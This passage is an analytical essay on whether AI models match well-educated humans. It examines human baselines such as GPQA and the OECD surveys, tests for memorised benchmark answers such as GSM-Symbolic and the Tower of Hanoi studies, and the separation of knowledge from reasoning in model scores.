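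Individuals would do very badly on the whole exam. A chemist whose specialty accounts for 50 of the questions would score 2% if she answered all of those correctly and left the rest blank. o1 scored below 10% when the exam appeared in January 2025, but it may have outscored most of the specialists who wrote the questions, had they tried the whole exam. Its score was low partly because the organisers had rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, though many readers took it as a sign of how far models were behind people.

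Without a human baseline, scores on the exam can rank models against each other but can't place them above or below human level. Researchers could set a baseline by giving each of the 2,500 questions to several specialists in its field who had not seen it before, with a stated time limit and reference materials. This would give a specialist score for each field, which is what most people seem to have in mind when they ask whether a model has "beaten the experts".

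### Ordinary adults

Tests such as GPQA compare models with a small minority of people. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has far better data on everyone else. Its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests how well people aged 16 to 65 read and use numbers. The latest round covered about 160,000 people in 31 countries, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating*.

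The OECD has used this survey to compare AI with adults, but no AI system took the test. As the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* explains, 11 computer scientists judged in 2021 whether AI could answer each question. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning later joined them for numeracy. If most of the experts thought AI could answer a question, it counted as correct. The survey groups adults into proficiency levels, and the results were:

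| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI, according to most experts | 80% | 66% |
| Average adult | 50% | 57% |
| Adults at Level 3 | 67% | 74% |
| Adults at Level 4 | 86% | 90% |

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* concluded that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. Its evidence on human performance is much stronger than GPQA's, but its evidence on AI is much weaker because experts had to imagine what existing techniques could do after up to a year of adaptation costing no more than $1 million. Adults take the survey without a comparable period of tailored preparation.

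The numeracy result is especially shaky. Five experts thought AI would fail most of the questions and five thought it would pass most of them, so a single vote often decided the outcome. One group had imagined separate programs for different questions, and the other had imagined one system with general mathematical ability. They largely agreed that separate programs were possible but that a general system was not yet possible.

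These judgements also came before ChatGPT. The experts forecast that AI would solve every question in both parts by 2026, which is plausible given what models can now do in mathematics. Running a late-2026 model on the survey's questions would be a far better test than relying on that forecast, provided the questions were not in its training data.

In the literacy column, the verdict depends on the comparison group. AI's estimated score of 80% was well above the average adult's and above that of adults at Level 3, but below that of adults at Level 4. Only about one adult in ten performs better than Level 3. So in 2021, AI had reached the level of a well-educated human if "well-educated" means Level 3, but not if it means Level 4.

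The OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information processing skills among adults* reports that qualifications do not always match measured skills, even among people who have just earned them. A baseline of university graduates would therefore include different people from a baseline of skilled readers. The human baseline can also change over time. Literacy and numeracy fell or stagnated in most OECD countries over the past decade, and if adults' scores keep falling, an unchanged model will outperform a growing share of them.

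Even a survey of 31 countries leaves out most of the world. Romero and colleagues propose measuring difficulty against everyone alive. If a fraction *p* of the world's people could answer a question, its level is −log(*p*), where the base of the logarithm is chosen for each ability. In base 10, a question is at level 1 if one person in ten could answer it, and at level 2 if one in 100 could.

A question that half of a group of graduate students can answer might be at level 1 or 2 on this scale, so matching those students would mean outperforming most of humanity. Finding *p* is difficult because nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues start with results from school and adult tests and ask a language model to adjust them for age, schooling and language. The best versions of this method had low errors when checked on known groups, but no one can check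 the worldwide estimates this way.

### The OECD's capability scales

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in trial form in June 2025, cover a wider range of abilities. They rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and robotics. Level 5 on each scale means AI can reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. Thirty specialists developed the scales and 25 others reviewed them, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. They drew on tests where these existed and used their own judgement elsewhere.

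The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* places the best AI of November 2024 at level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory. It places AI at level 2 in the other five areas, including problem solving and social interaction. The specialists considered o1-preview but thought early reasoning models were still too unreliable to earn a higher rating in problem solving.

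A rating of 2 or 3 out of 5 does not mean that AI has about half of human ability. The OECD built the scales by putting what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, and it acknowledges that the ratings of 2 and 3 are an indirect consequence of this. It also lists as a limitation that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

The ratings also draw on different systems, so they can't show whether any single model has an educated person's range of abilities. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, earned the top rating in creativity. In problem solving, older rule-based programs earned the rating of 2, while language models were at level 1.

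The OECD left o3 and later reasoning models for the next edition and planned its first update for early 2026. In May 2026 it used the indicators to estimate how close AI comes to meeting the requirements of different occupations, and found the smallest gaps in routine information processing and administrative work. The November 2024 ratings are still useful as a list of abilities that examinations leave out, but they are too old to establish what the models of late 2026 can do.

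### When models outscore everyone

Human baselines matter most when scores are close, and on GPQA Diamond they have largely stopped mattering because GPT-6 Astra outscores every group that took the test. o1's lead of about eight points was small enough to be explained by the experts being tired or poorly matched. GPT-6 Astra leads the same experts by about 27 points, and leads even the original experts' inflated score by 15. A typical PhD would need a true score of 96% to match it, and better pay or more time seems unlikely to add that much.

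By 2024, o1 was already better than most graduates at this kind of question. Skilled non-experts with web access scored 34% on the full test, while o1 scored 77% on the harder part of it. That gap is wide enough to support the conclusion without a more careful survey of graduates. Microsoft's diagnostic cases are similar, since access to reference works raised physicians' scores considerably but still left them far behind.

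The reply fails when the people who took the test are less skilled than the people the claim is about. A model that beats every individual might still lose to a panel whose members each answer questions in their own specialty and discuss the difficult ones. Anyone who claims that a model equals all specialists combined would need to test such a panel, with tools and plenty of time. The reply also doesn't apply to Humanity's Last Exam, because no group of people has taken the whole test.

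A good human baseline is still useful after a model exceeds it, because it shows which questions people find easy. A model that scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond gets about seven questions wrong. If nearly all experts in the field get those seven right, the model has a weakness that its total score doesn't show. If the experts miss them too, the questions may be very hard, or the answer key may be wrong.

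## Whether models recall the test questions

GPT-6 Astra's 27-point lead over PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond would mean little if the model had trained on the answers. The questions date from 2023, and later models may have trained on copies of them. The argument that models have reached human level therefore has a third premise, that their high scores do not come from recalling the test questions.

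Remembering can mean more than one thing. Suppose a test asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A model could arrive at the right answer, $31, in three ways:

- It has memorised the answer. The question was in its training data, and it would probably fail if the call lasted 50 minutes.
- It has memorised the question type. It has a routine for prices that change partway through, so new numbers cause no trouble, but an unusual extra condition might.
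- It has a method that carries over to new questions. It works out what each sentence implies for the price, so it can also handle a tariff unlike any in its training data.

A memorised answer is no evidence of ability. Knowing how to solve a familiar type of question is a real but narrower skill, and educated people, including experienced physicians, rely on it too. But someone who had only this skill would be stuck whenever a problem didn't fit a type they knew.

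### Cases from after the training cutoff

One way to check for recall is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. Brodeur and colleagues did this for o1-preview, whose pre-training ended in October 2023. The model could have trained on the older hospital conference cases in their study, but not on the newer ones. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time (P = 0.59).

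Brodeur and colleagues correctly report no evidence of a significant difference between older and newer cases, but their result does not show that performance was the same. Given 112 correct diagnoses in 143 cases, the reported percentages fit only one split, 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones. A standard test on those counts reproduces the reported P value of 0.59. The model scored 6.3 points lower on the newer cases, with a 95% interval from about 10 points higher to 23 points lower. With only 34 newer cases, the comparison would probably have missed any drop much smaller than 25 points.

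Recall could therefore have raised o1-preview's score considerably, but it is unlikely to explain the whole lead over physicians. The interval for its score on the newer cases alone runs from about 57% to 85%, while internists who could search the internet listed the correct diagnosis in 44.5% of a similar set.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Some older cases may never have been in the training data, which would make the effect of memorising the others look smaller. The newer cases might also be harder or easier than the older ones. A new case can still resemble older ones if it describes a well-known disease in the journal's usual format.

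Models are less likely to have memorised answers to tests that use unpublished material, such as the six landmark cases and the emergency patients' notes. The o1 models did well on both.

Comparing models' scores on older and newer tests is more convincing if people have taken both tests. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, makes this comparison for the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics contests. People scored higher in 2025, so the newer questions were probably no harder. But the models in the study, versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, did worse on them. This suggests that the 2024 questions were in the models' training data, although the students who entered in the two years may not have been equally strong.

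### Fresh copies of a test

Researchers can also write a new version of an old test. The data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, by commissioning new problems of similar style and complexity. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new set, GSM1k, than on GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on the new set at almost every size.

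The team then looked for signs of memorisation. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and an unusually high probability for the exact wording of a question suggests that the model trained on it. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops in score on the new ones. The relationship was moderate, with a model's rank on one measure accounting for about 36% of the variation in its rank on the other (r² = 0.36). Some models had probably memorised part of the test, but even the largest drop was small compared with the drop expected from a model that relied entirely on remembered answers.

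GSM1k cannot show whether a model has memorised a question type or learned a more general method, because its makers deliberately copied the original test's question types. A new copy of a test also stops ruling out recall once its questions leak. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) address leaks in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* with MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark whose questions researchers can regenerate. They tested six frontier models on it.

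### Changed names, numbers and clauses

Altering existing questions gives researchers more control over what is new. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on these 5,000 questions than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. The team suggested that models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

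The evidence for a general drop was weaker than it looked, because all 25 models answered the same 100 originals. For 21 of them, the score on the originals was above the middle of the range of scores on the variants. But if the originals happened to be slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would do better on them without having memorised anything.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, so the originals do seem to have been easier in that respect. They retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates, and only eight showed a significant change. Adjusting for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of those eight.

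The remaining drops had several likely causes. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 stopped losing points on the variants when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so arithmetic errors probably caused its drop. Only two models had drops for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than learned patterns. All 20 models were small by current standards, and, as with o1-preview's 34 newer cases, a non-significant drop does not prove that there was no drop.

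*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) separated logical errors from arithmetic errors. When the numbers in the questions were changed, logical errors rose by 6 percentage points for Google's small Gemma 2 2B and by about 1 point for GPT-4o. Two other small models made fewer logical errors.

Mirzadeh's team also added clauses to the problems so that solving them took more steps. In one version of the phone question, the price drops again after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25% discount. Scores fell as clauses were added, but people would probably make more mistakes too, so the drop is weak evidence of recall.

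Their most revealing change was to add a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On questions changed this way, accuracy fell by more than 65% for the worst-affected model, and o1-preview also declined significantly. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question often didn't help, although it helped some weaker models a lot.

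A memorised question type can explain the kiwi mistake, but a memorised answer can't, because the numbers were new. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a routine that uses every number usually works. The mistake could also come from a reasonable reading of the question, since a reader might suppose the writer mentioned the small kiwis because they shouldn't count.

These results are now mostly out of date. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did far worse when distracting information was added, and the stronger models handled most of the rewording and reformatting.

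*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models still lost accuracy on some altered olympiad problems. The changes included renaming variables, moving a problem to a different setting, and expert edits that exploited mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. The published results are only examples of these drops, so they don't show how common the drops are.

### "None of the other answers"

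Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to medicine, using a technique from *None of the Others* (2025). They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether that option was now correct and approved 68 of the questions. Six models answered both versions of those 68:

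| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The middle row gives ranges because the paper's text and table differ on which of those three models lost the most. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1's score dropped by six questions, and the interval for that drop is 2.7 to 18.9 points.

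Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would score the same on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. But the altered question is a different task, because a test-taker can no longer just recognise the best option on the page. She has to think of the missing answer herself or be confident enough to reject every option she can see. Someone with partial knowledge could easily get the original question right and the altered one wrong.

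Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" also does not clearly detect memorised answers. A model that had memorised "Reassurance" as the answer to a question could still choose the new option correctly because "Reassurance" was missing. The large drops in accuracy may instead reflect a tendency to pick the most plausible option, which works on nearly every ordinary examination. That tendency would still be a weakness, since a doctor sometimes has to conclude that none of the obvious diagnoses fits.

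The clinician checked the questions, but no physicians took the test, so the drop in the models' scores can't be compared with a drop in human scores. The six models also date from 2024 and early 2025. The difference between the reasoning models and the rest suggests that current models' scores would drop less, but the test would have to be repeated with them to confirm this.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) looked for pattern matching in a different way, by having ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, diagnose hospital patients and justify their answers. Across 3,033 answers, the scores for diagnosis and reasoning never differed by three points or more. This makes it less likely that models were naming the right disease without being able to support it. The paper's conclusion that the result rules out superficial pattern matching goes too far, because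 a model that recognised a familiar disease could also recite the textbook reasons for it and score high on both.

### Making a puzzle longer

Shojaee's team at Apple wanted problems they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. A model with a general method should in principle solve a puzzle of any size.

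The reasoning models in the study, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help.

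Results on another puzzle, River Crossing, bear more directly on recall. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the model had seen fewer examples. If so, its success on Tower of Hanoi would be evidence that it had memorised that type of question.

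*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the experiment's design. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Tower of Hanoi answers could also exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text), which allows only 12 or 13 disks at about ten tokens per move. The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows a simple rule.

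The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct. The Apple team removed them in a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The objection about length doesn't explain the main result, because the 255 moves needed for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen replies that models may cut a list short even when they have room to finish it. But the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40, so the models were making mistakes as well as stopping early.

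Occasional slips could still make scores collapse. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete the five-disk puzzle on 73% of attempts, the eight-disk puzzle on 8%, and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. Its score would fall almost to zero even though it understood the puzzle equally well at every size. A person writing out the 255 moves for eight disks might have similar trouble, but the Apple team didn't test any people.

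Lawsen also asked models to write a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they usually wrote a correct one. He acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Even with more trials, the result would be weak evidence of a general method, because programming textbooks often include this program and the models could have memorised it.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still failed at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, so long answers were not the whole problem. But it reliably solved a River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. Evidently, the model can produce a long solution by repeating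 a short routine, but has more trouble searching for a rare one.

Models from late 2025 and 2026 can solve harder problems than earlier models could, but they still have limits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and found that performance still collapsed sharply as solutions grew longer. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6, on unfamiliar problems based on circuits. Without tools, Opus solved six of the ten shallowest problems and Sol solved all ten, but both collapsed on much deeper ones. When they could write and run code, both solved all ten shallow problems and did far better on the deep ones.

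That improvement is hard to attribute to recall, because a textbook program wouldn't solve an unfamiliar circuit. It suggests that the models could work out a suitable procedure but couldn't reliably carry out hundreds of steps unaided. People also use paper or a computer for such work.

More direct evidence also suggests that a model can apply a method it has learned to problems that look different. In Blocks World, another of Apple's four puzzles, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro still did well when the researchers disguised the puzzle as a different kind of problem. A model that had only learned to recognise block-stacking questions should have done much worse.

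### Whether people lose points too

A drop in a model's score on altered questions is evidence against human-level ability only if people's scores would drop less. Mirzadeh's team wrote that a pupil who understood the mathematics wouldn't be so affected by a change of names, but they didn't test any pupils. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) recommends giving altered problems to people, partly because a question that no method answers correctly may be ambiguous.

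Schoolchildren do make mistakes like the one with the kiwis. In a well-known classroom problem, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and children are asked the captain's age. Many add the numbers and answer 36. They have learned that school problems have an answer and that the numbers are there to be used. Educated adults would presumably do better, but finding out how much better requires testing them.

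When test questions are altered, a model's score on the altered version matters as well as how far the score dropped. Suppose a model falls from 95% to 80% while people fall from 70% to 68%. The model depends more than people do on the questions being familiar, so its original 25-point lead was exaggerated, but it still leads by 12 points on the altered questions.

Bedi's questions would be well suited to collecting the missing data on physicians. Researchers could give each physician half of the 68 questions in their original form and the other half altered, so that nobody saw both versions of the same question. If physicians scored 15 points lower on the altered questions, DeepSeek-R1's drop of 8.8 points would not count against it, but Llama's drop of 38 points would still count heavily against it.

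## Why broad knowledge can pass for general reasoning ability

A model can do well on questions it has never seen without much reasoning. Anyone who knows that scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C can answer a question about its cause, even if the wording is new. If a test contains enough questions like this, a high score is evidence of wide knowledge but does not prove the fourth premise, that scores reflect reasoning and not only knowledge. Examiners seldom worry about this with people, because people who know a lot also tend to reason well. This may not hold for language models, because they learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

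### Crystallised knowledge, fluid reasoning and the general factor

In 1943, the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into crystallised knowledge, such as the meaning of "arid" or the method for long division, and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Psychologists often test fluid reasoning with matrices, which are grids of shapes with one shape missing. The test-taker has to work out the rule behind the grid and choose the shape that fits.

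No test measures only knowledge or only reasoning. Long division takes some reasoning, and practice helps with matrix puzzles. Cattell designed a "culture fair" test in 1949 to remove the effects of schooling and background, but later researchers concluded that this is very hard.

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, as Charles Spearman noted in 1904. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A single statistical dimension, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores. It summarises how scores rise and fall together but doesn't explain why. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson objected to Spearman that the same pattern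 could arise if each test drew on many small abilities, some of them shared between tests.

These correlations allow a vocabulary test to predict reasoning. If vocabulary and matrix scores have a correlation of 0.5, people two standard deviations above average in vocabulary (about the top 2%) will on average be one standard deviation above average on matrices (about the top 16%). One likely reason for the correlation is that people learn most words by working out their meaning from context, and those who are better at this learn more words from the same amount of reading. Good schooling also tends to improve both scores.

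Suppose two pupils each read 100 books. One remembers 40 facts from each and the other 20, so they end up knowing 4,000 and 2,000 facts. Since they read the same amount, we can tell from their totals who learns more from a book. A machine that remembered only one fact per book would know a million facts after a million books, but we could tell almost nothing from that total about how well it learns. Likewise, a language model's knowledge of rare words is poor evidence of how well it reasons.

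### How knowledge raises a total score

If some questions on a test require only knowledge and the rest only reasoning, the total score is a weighted sum:

S = wK + (1 − w)R

Here K is the percentage of knowledge questions answered correctly, R is the percentage of reasoning questions answered correctly, and w is the share of the test made up of knowledge questions. Take an invented model that is excellent at recall and mediocre at reasoning, and a person with the opposite strengths:

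| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Total, 70% knowledge questions | Total, 30% knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95 | 50 | 81.5 | 63.5 |
| Person | 70 | 80 | 73 | 77 |

On the first test the model leads by 8.5 points, although the person is 30 points better at reasoning. The model comes out ahead whenever knowledge questions make up more than about 55% of the test. Models with different abilities can also get the same total. A model that scored 80 on knowledge and 85 on reasoning would get 81.5 on the first test too, despite being better than the person at both.

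The sum assumes that knowledge can make up for weak reasoning, but some questions require both. Suppose every question required a fact and a correct inference from it, and success at one were independent of success at the other. The model would then answer 47.5% of the questions correctly (0.95 × 0.50) and the person 56% (0.70 × 0.80). So a high score on questions that require both is much better evidence of reasoning than the same score on a mixture of questions that each test only one. It is difficult to tell which questions require both, because one person may have to work out an answer that another remembers.

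### Chollet and Gignac on skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at any single task is the wrong thing to measure. He points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using abilities that would also serve for many other skills. Playing chess well is therefore evidence of a person's intelligence. A chess program, however, may have acquired its skill from its programmers, in which case the intelligence was mostly theirs. Developers can also raise a system's skill by adding training data, which hides how well the system copes with anything new.

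Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates this as a ratio: the speed of learning new skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the learner needed. Suppose one person reaches a certain standard at a new board game after five games, and another reaches it after 50. The first looks ten times as efficient, but she isn't if she had already spent years playing a nearly identical game.

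The ratio is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what counts as the model's experience. If a model learns a new code from three examples in a prompt, its experience could be only those examples, or it could also include everything in its training data. The model might be more efficient than a person if only the examples count, but it would be far less efficient if the training data counts too. People also start with some inborn knowledge, which Chollet counts along with experience.

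Critics accept that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubt that it is the whole of it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises this doubt and suggests that intelligence may be a capacity rather than a process. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that Chollet's approach, which uses the ARC-AGI puzzles as its test, could measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. A practical objection is that a patient would care more about a surgeon's skill than about whether she took twice as long as her classmates to qualify. A model could likewise perform at the level of a well-educated adult after very inefficient training. Chollet's argument is more useful as a warning that a skill gained through huge amounts of practice may not extend to the next task.

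Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai draw a related distinction between achievement and intelligence. They define artificial intelligence as a system's maximum capacity to complete *novel* standardised tasks. A pupil who has spent months on practice papers and a pupil who has never seen the format might get the same mark, but only the second pupil's mark is good evidence that the pupil can handle new problems. According to Ilić and Gignac, Gignac and Szodorai think language models' performance may be better evidence of "artificial achievement" than of intelligence.

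After IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving computers new intelligence tests written by experts. In the easier version, programmers could add data and algorithms once they knew what the tests involved. In the harder version, the computer would have to rely on the data and algorithms it already had. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models meet the harder condition to some extent, because developers are not supposed to train them on the tests. But developers do train them on vast numbers of similar problems, so how new a test is to a model is a matter of degree, and neither "achievement" nor "intelligence" alone probably describes any model exactly.

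### A general factor among models

Ilić and Gignac tested whether models that are good at one task are usually good at others, a pattern that might seem to show general ability. They treated the models as if they were people taking a battery of mental tests. They began with 3,862 models from the public site Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The 12 tests covered general knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning.

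The correlations between the tests were all positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Both figures are higher than is usual for people, partly because the tests were long and reliable and included no visual or spatial problems. When Ilić and Gignac looked at only the six shorter tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human range.

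*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. The paper treats this both as strong evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. An earlier study led by Ryan Burnell, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors among 29 models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the "comprehension" factor combined tests of factual knowledge with tests of deductive reasoning, so the three factors did not separate knowledge from reasoning.

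Epoch AI goes a step further and gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. It is a form of item-response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a common version, the expected score of a model with ability θ on a test of difficulty b is

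1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If a is 1 and ability is two units higher, it is 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results together. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the index covers coding, mathematics, work as an agent, knowledge and writing, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

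The choice of benchmarks seems to matter little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch's index with one built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. But giving each model one number assumes that one number is enough, so the index can't show whether knowledge and reasoning are separate.

A common factor also need not come from one underlying ability. Towns with more dentists tend to have more cinemas because both numbers depend on population. Similarly, developers who can afford more computing power usually also have more text, better engineers and more practice problems. Knowledge and reasoning could therefore improve together from one model to the next even if different parts of the training produced them.

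Researchers can check for such a shared cause by asking how much correlation remains among models that are equal in the suspected cause. If two tests have a correlation of r with each other and each has a correlation of s with the cause, the remaining correlation is

(r − s²) / (1 − s²).

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of adjustable values in a model, the usual measure of its size. If each test had that correlation with size, controlling for size would lower the average correlation between tests only from 0.73 to 0.62, so size alone can't explain the pattern. But size is a crude measure of training. If a fuller measure, including the amount and quality of the data, had a correlation of 0.8 with each test, controlling for it would lower the average to 0.25. Ilić and Gignac lacked this information for most of the models, so they can't tell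 whether the pattern reflects a single ability or generally better training.

The correlations they report also give reason to doubt that the tests isolated reasoning. They classed HellaSwag, in which the test-taker picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, as a measure of fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two mathematical tests in the same category, but at between 0.83 and 0.86 with the three knowledge tests. They acknowledge that none of their tests was a relatively pure measure of fluid reasoning.

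*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) suggests that the makeup of the general factor shifted across 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, as models began to hand over reasoning to tools such as calculators and code. The paper also found signs of specialisation beneath the general factor.

Even a real general factor would not show that models had reached human level, because it describes differences within a group, whatever the group's overall level. Researchers have found one in dogs and deer. Nor can it be used to convert a model's knowledge into a human level of reasoning. Height and weight tend to rise together in both children and dogs, but a chart based on children can't be used to estimate a dog's weight from its height.

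### Separating knowledge from reasoning in medical questions

A more direct approach is to score knowledge and reasoning separately. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks. One knowledge question is about which laboratory test to run on a sample from a patient with suspected rabies. In one reasoning question, a mechanic becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is pale and sweating, with narrow pupils and a wheeze. The test-taker has to infer that he has pesticide poisoning and then choose the antidote.

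The team trained a program to sort the questions, using examples that experts had already labelled. It agreed with the experts on 81% of new examples. A separate medical expert agreed with them on 79%, so even specialists sometimes disagree about which questions depend mainly on reasoning. A program that only counted words got 72%, because reasoning questions tend to be longer. The trained program classified only 32.8% of the questions as depending mainly on reasoning. The benchmarks as a whole are therefore close to the invented test in which 70% of the questions were about knowledge, although about two-thirds of the questions in MedQA, a set of licensing-style questions, depended mainly on reasoning.

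All the models Thapa and colleagues tested scored higher on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 77.0% on knowledge and 68.9% on reasoning. They conclude that models reason less well than they recall, but most of the gap for the general-purpose models comes from the mix of benchmarks. MedXpertQA, one of the hardest, supplied 40% of the reasoning questions and only 9% of the knowledge questions. On that benchmark, o4-mini scored slightly higher on reasoning (45.0%) than on knowledge (41.7%).

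Giving each benchmark the same weight in both averages removes this problem. The matched figures below weight each benchmark by its number of reasoning questions, and leave out two versions of a benchmark that had only seven knowledge questions each:

| Model | Knowledge, as reported | Reasoning, as reported | Knowledge, matched | Reasoning, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 65% | 66% |
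| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 62% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 56% | 56% |

The gaps of 8 to 15 points almost disappear. The study is good evidence that medical benchmarks mostly reward recall, but it isn't good evidence that these three models were worse at reasoning than at recall. It also can't show that they reasoned as well as physicians, because no physicians answered the questions.

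Models also scored an average of 5.1 points lower on the reasoning questions in *MediQAl*, a set of French medical examination questions. On questions without answer options, the gap was 13.7 points for GPT-4o and 8.3 for the reasoning model o3. The reasoning questions may have been harder here too, but that would not explain why the gap was smaller for o3, which answered the same questions.

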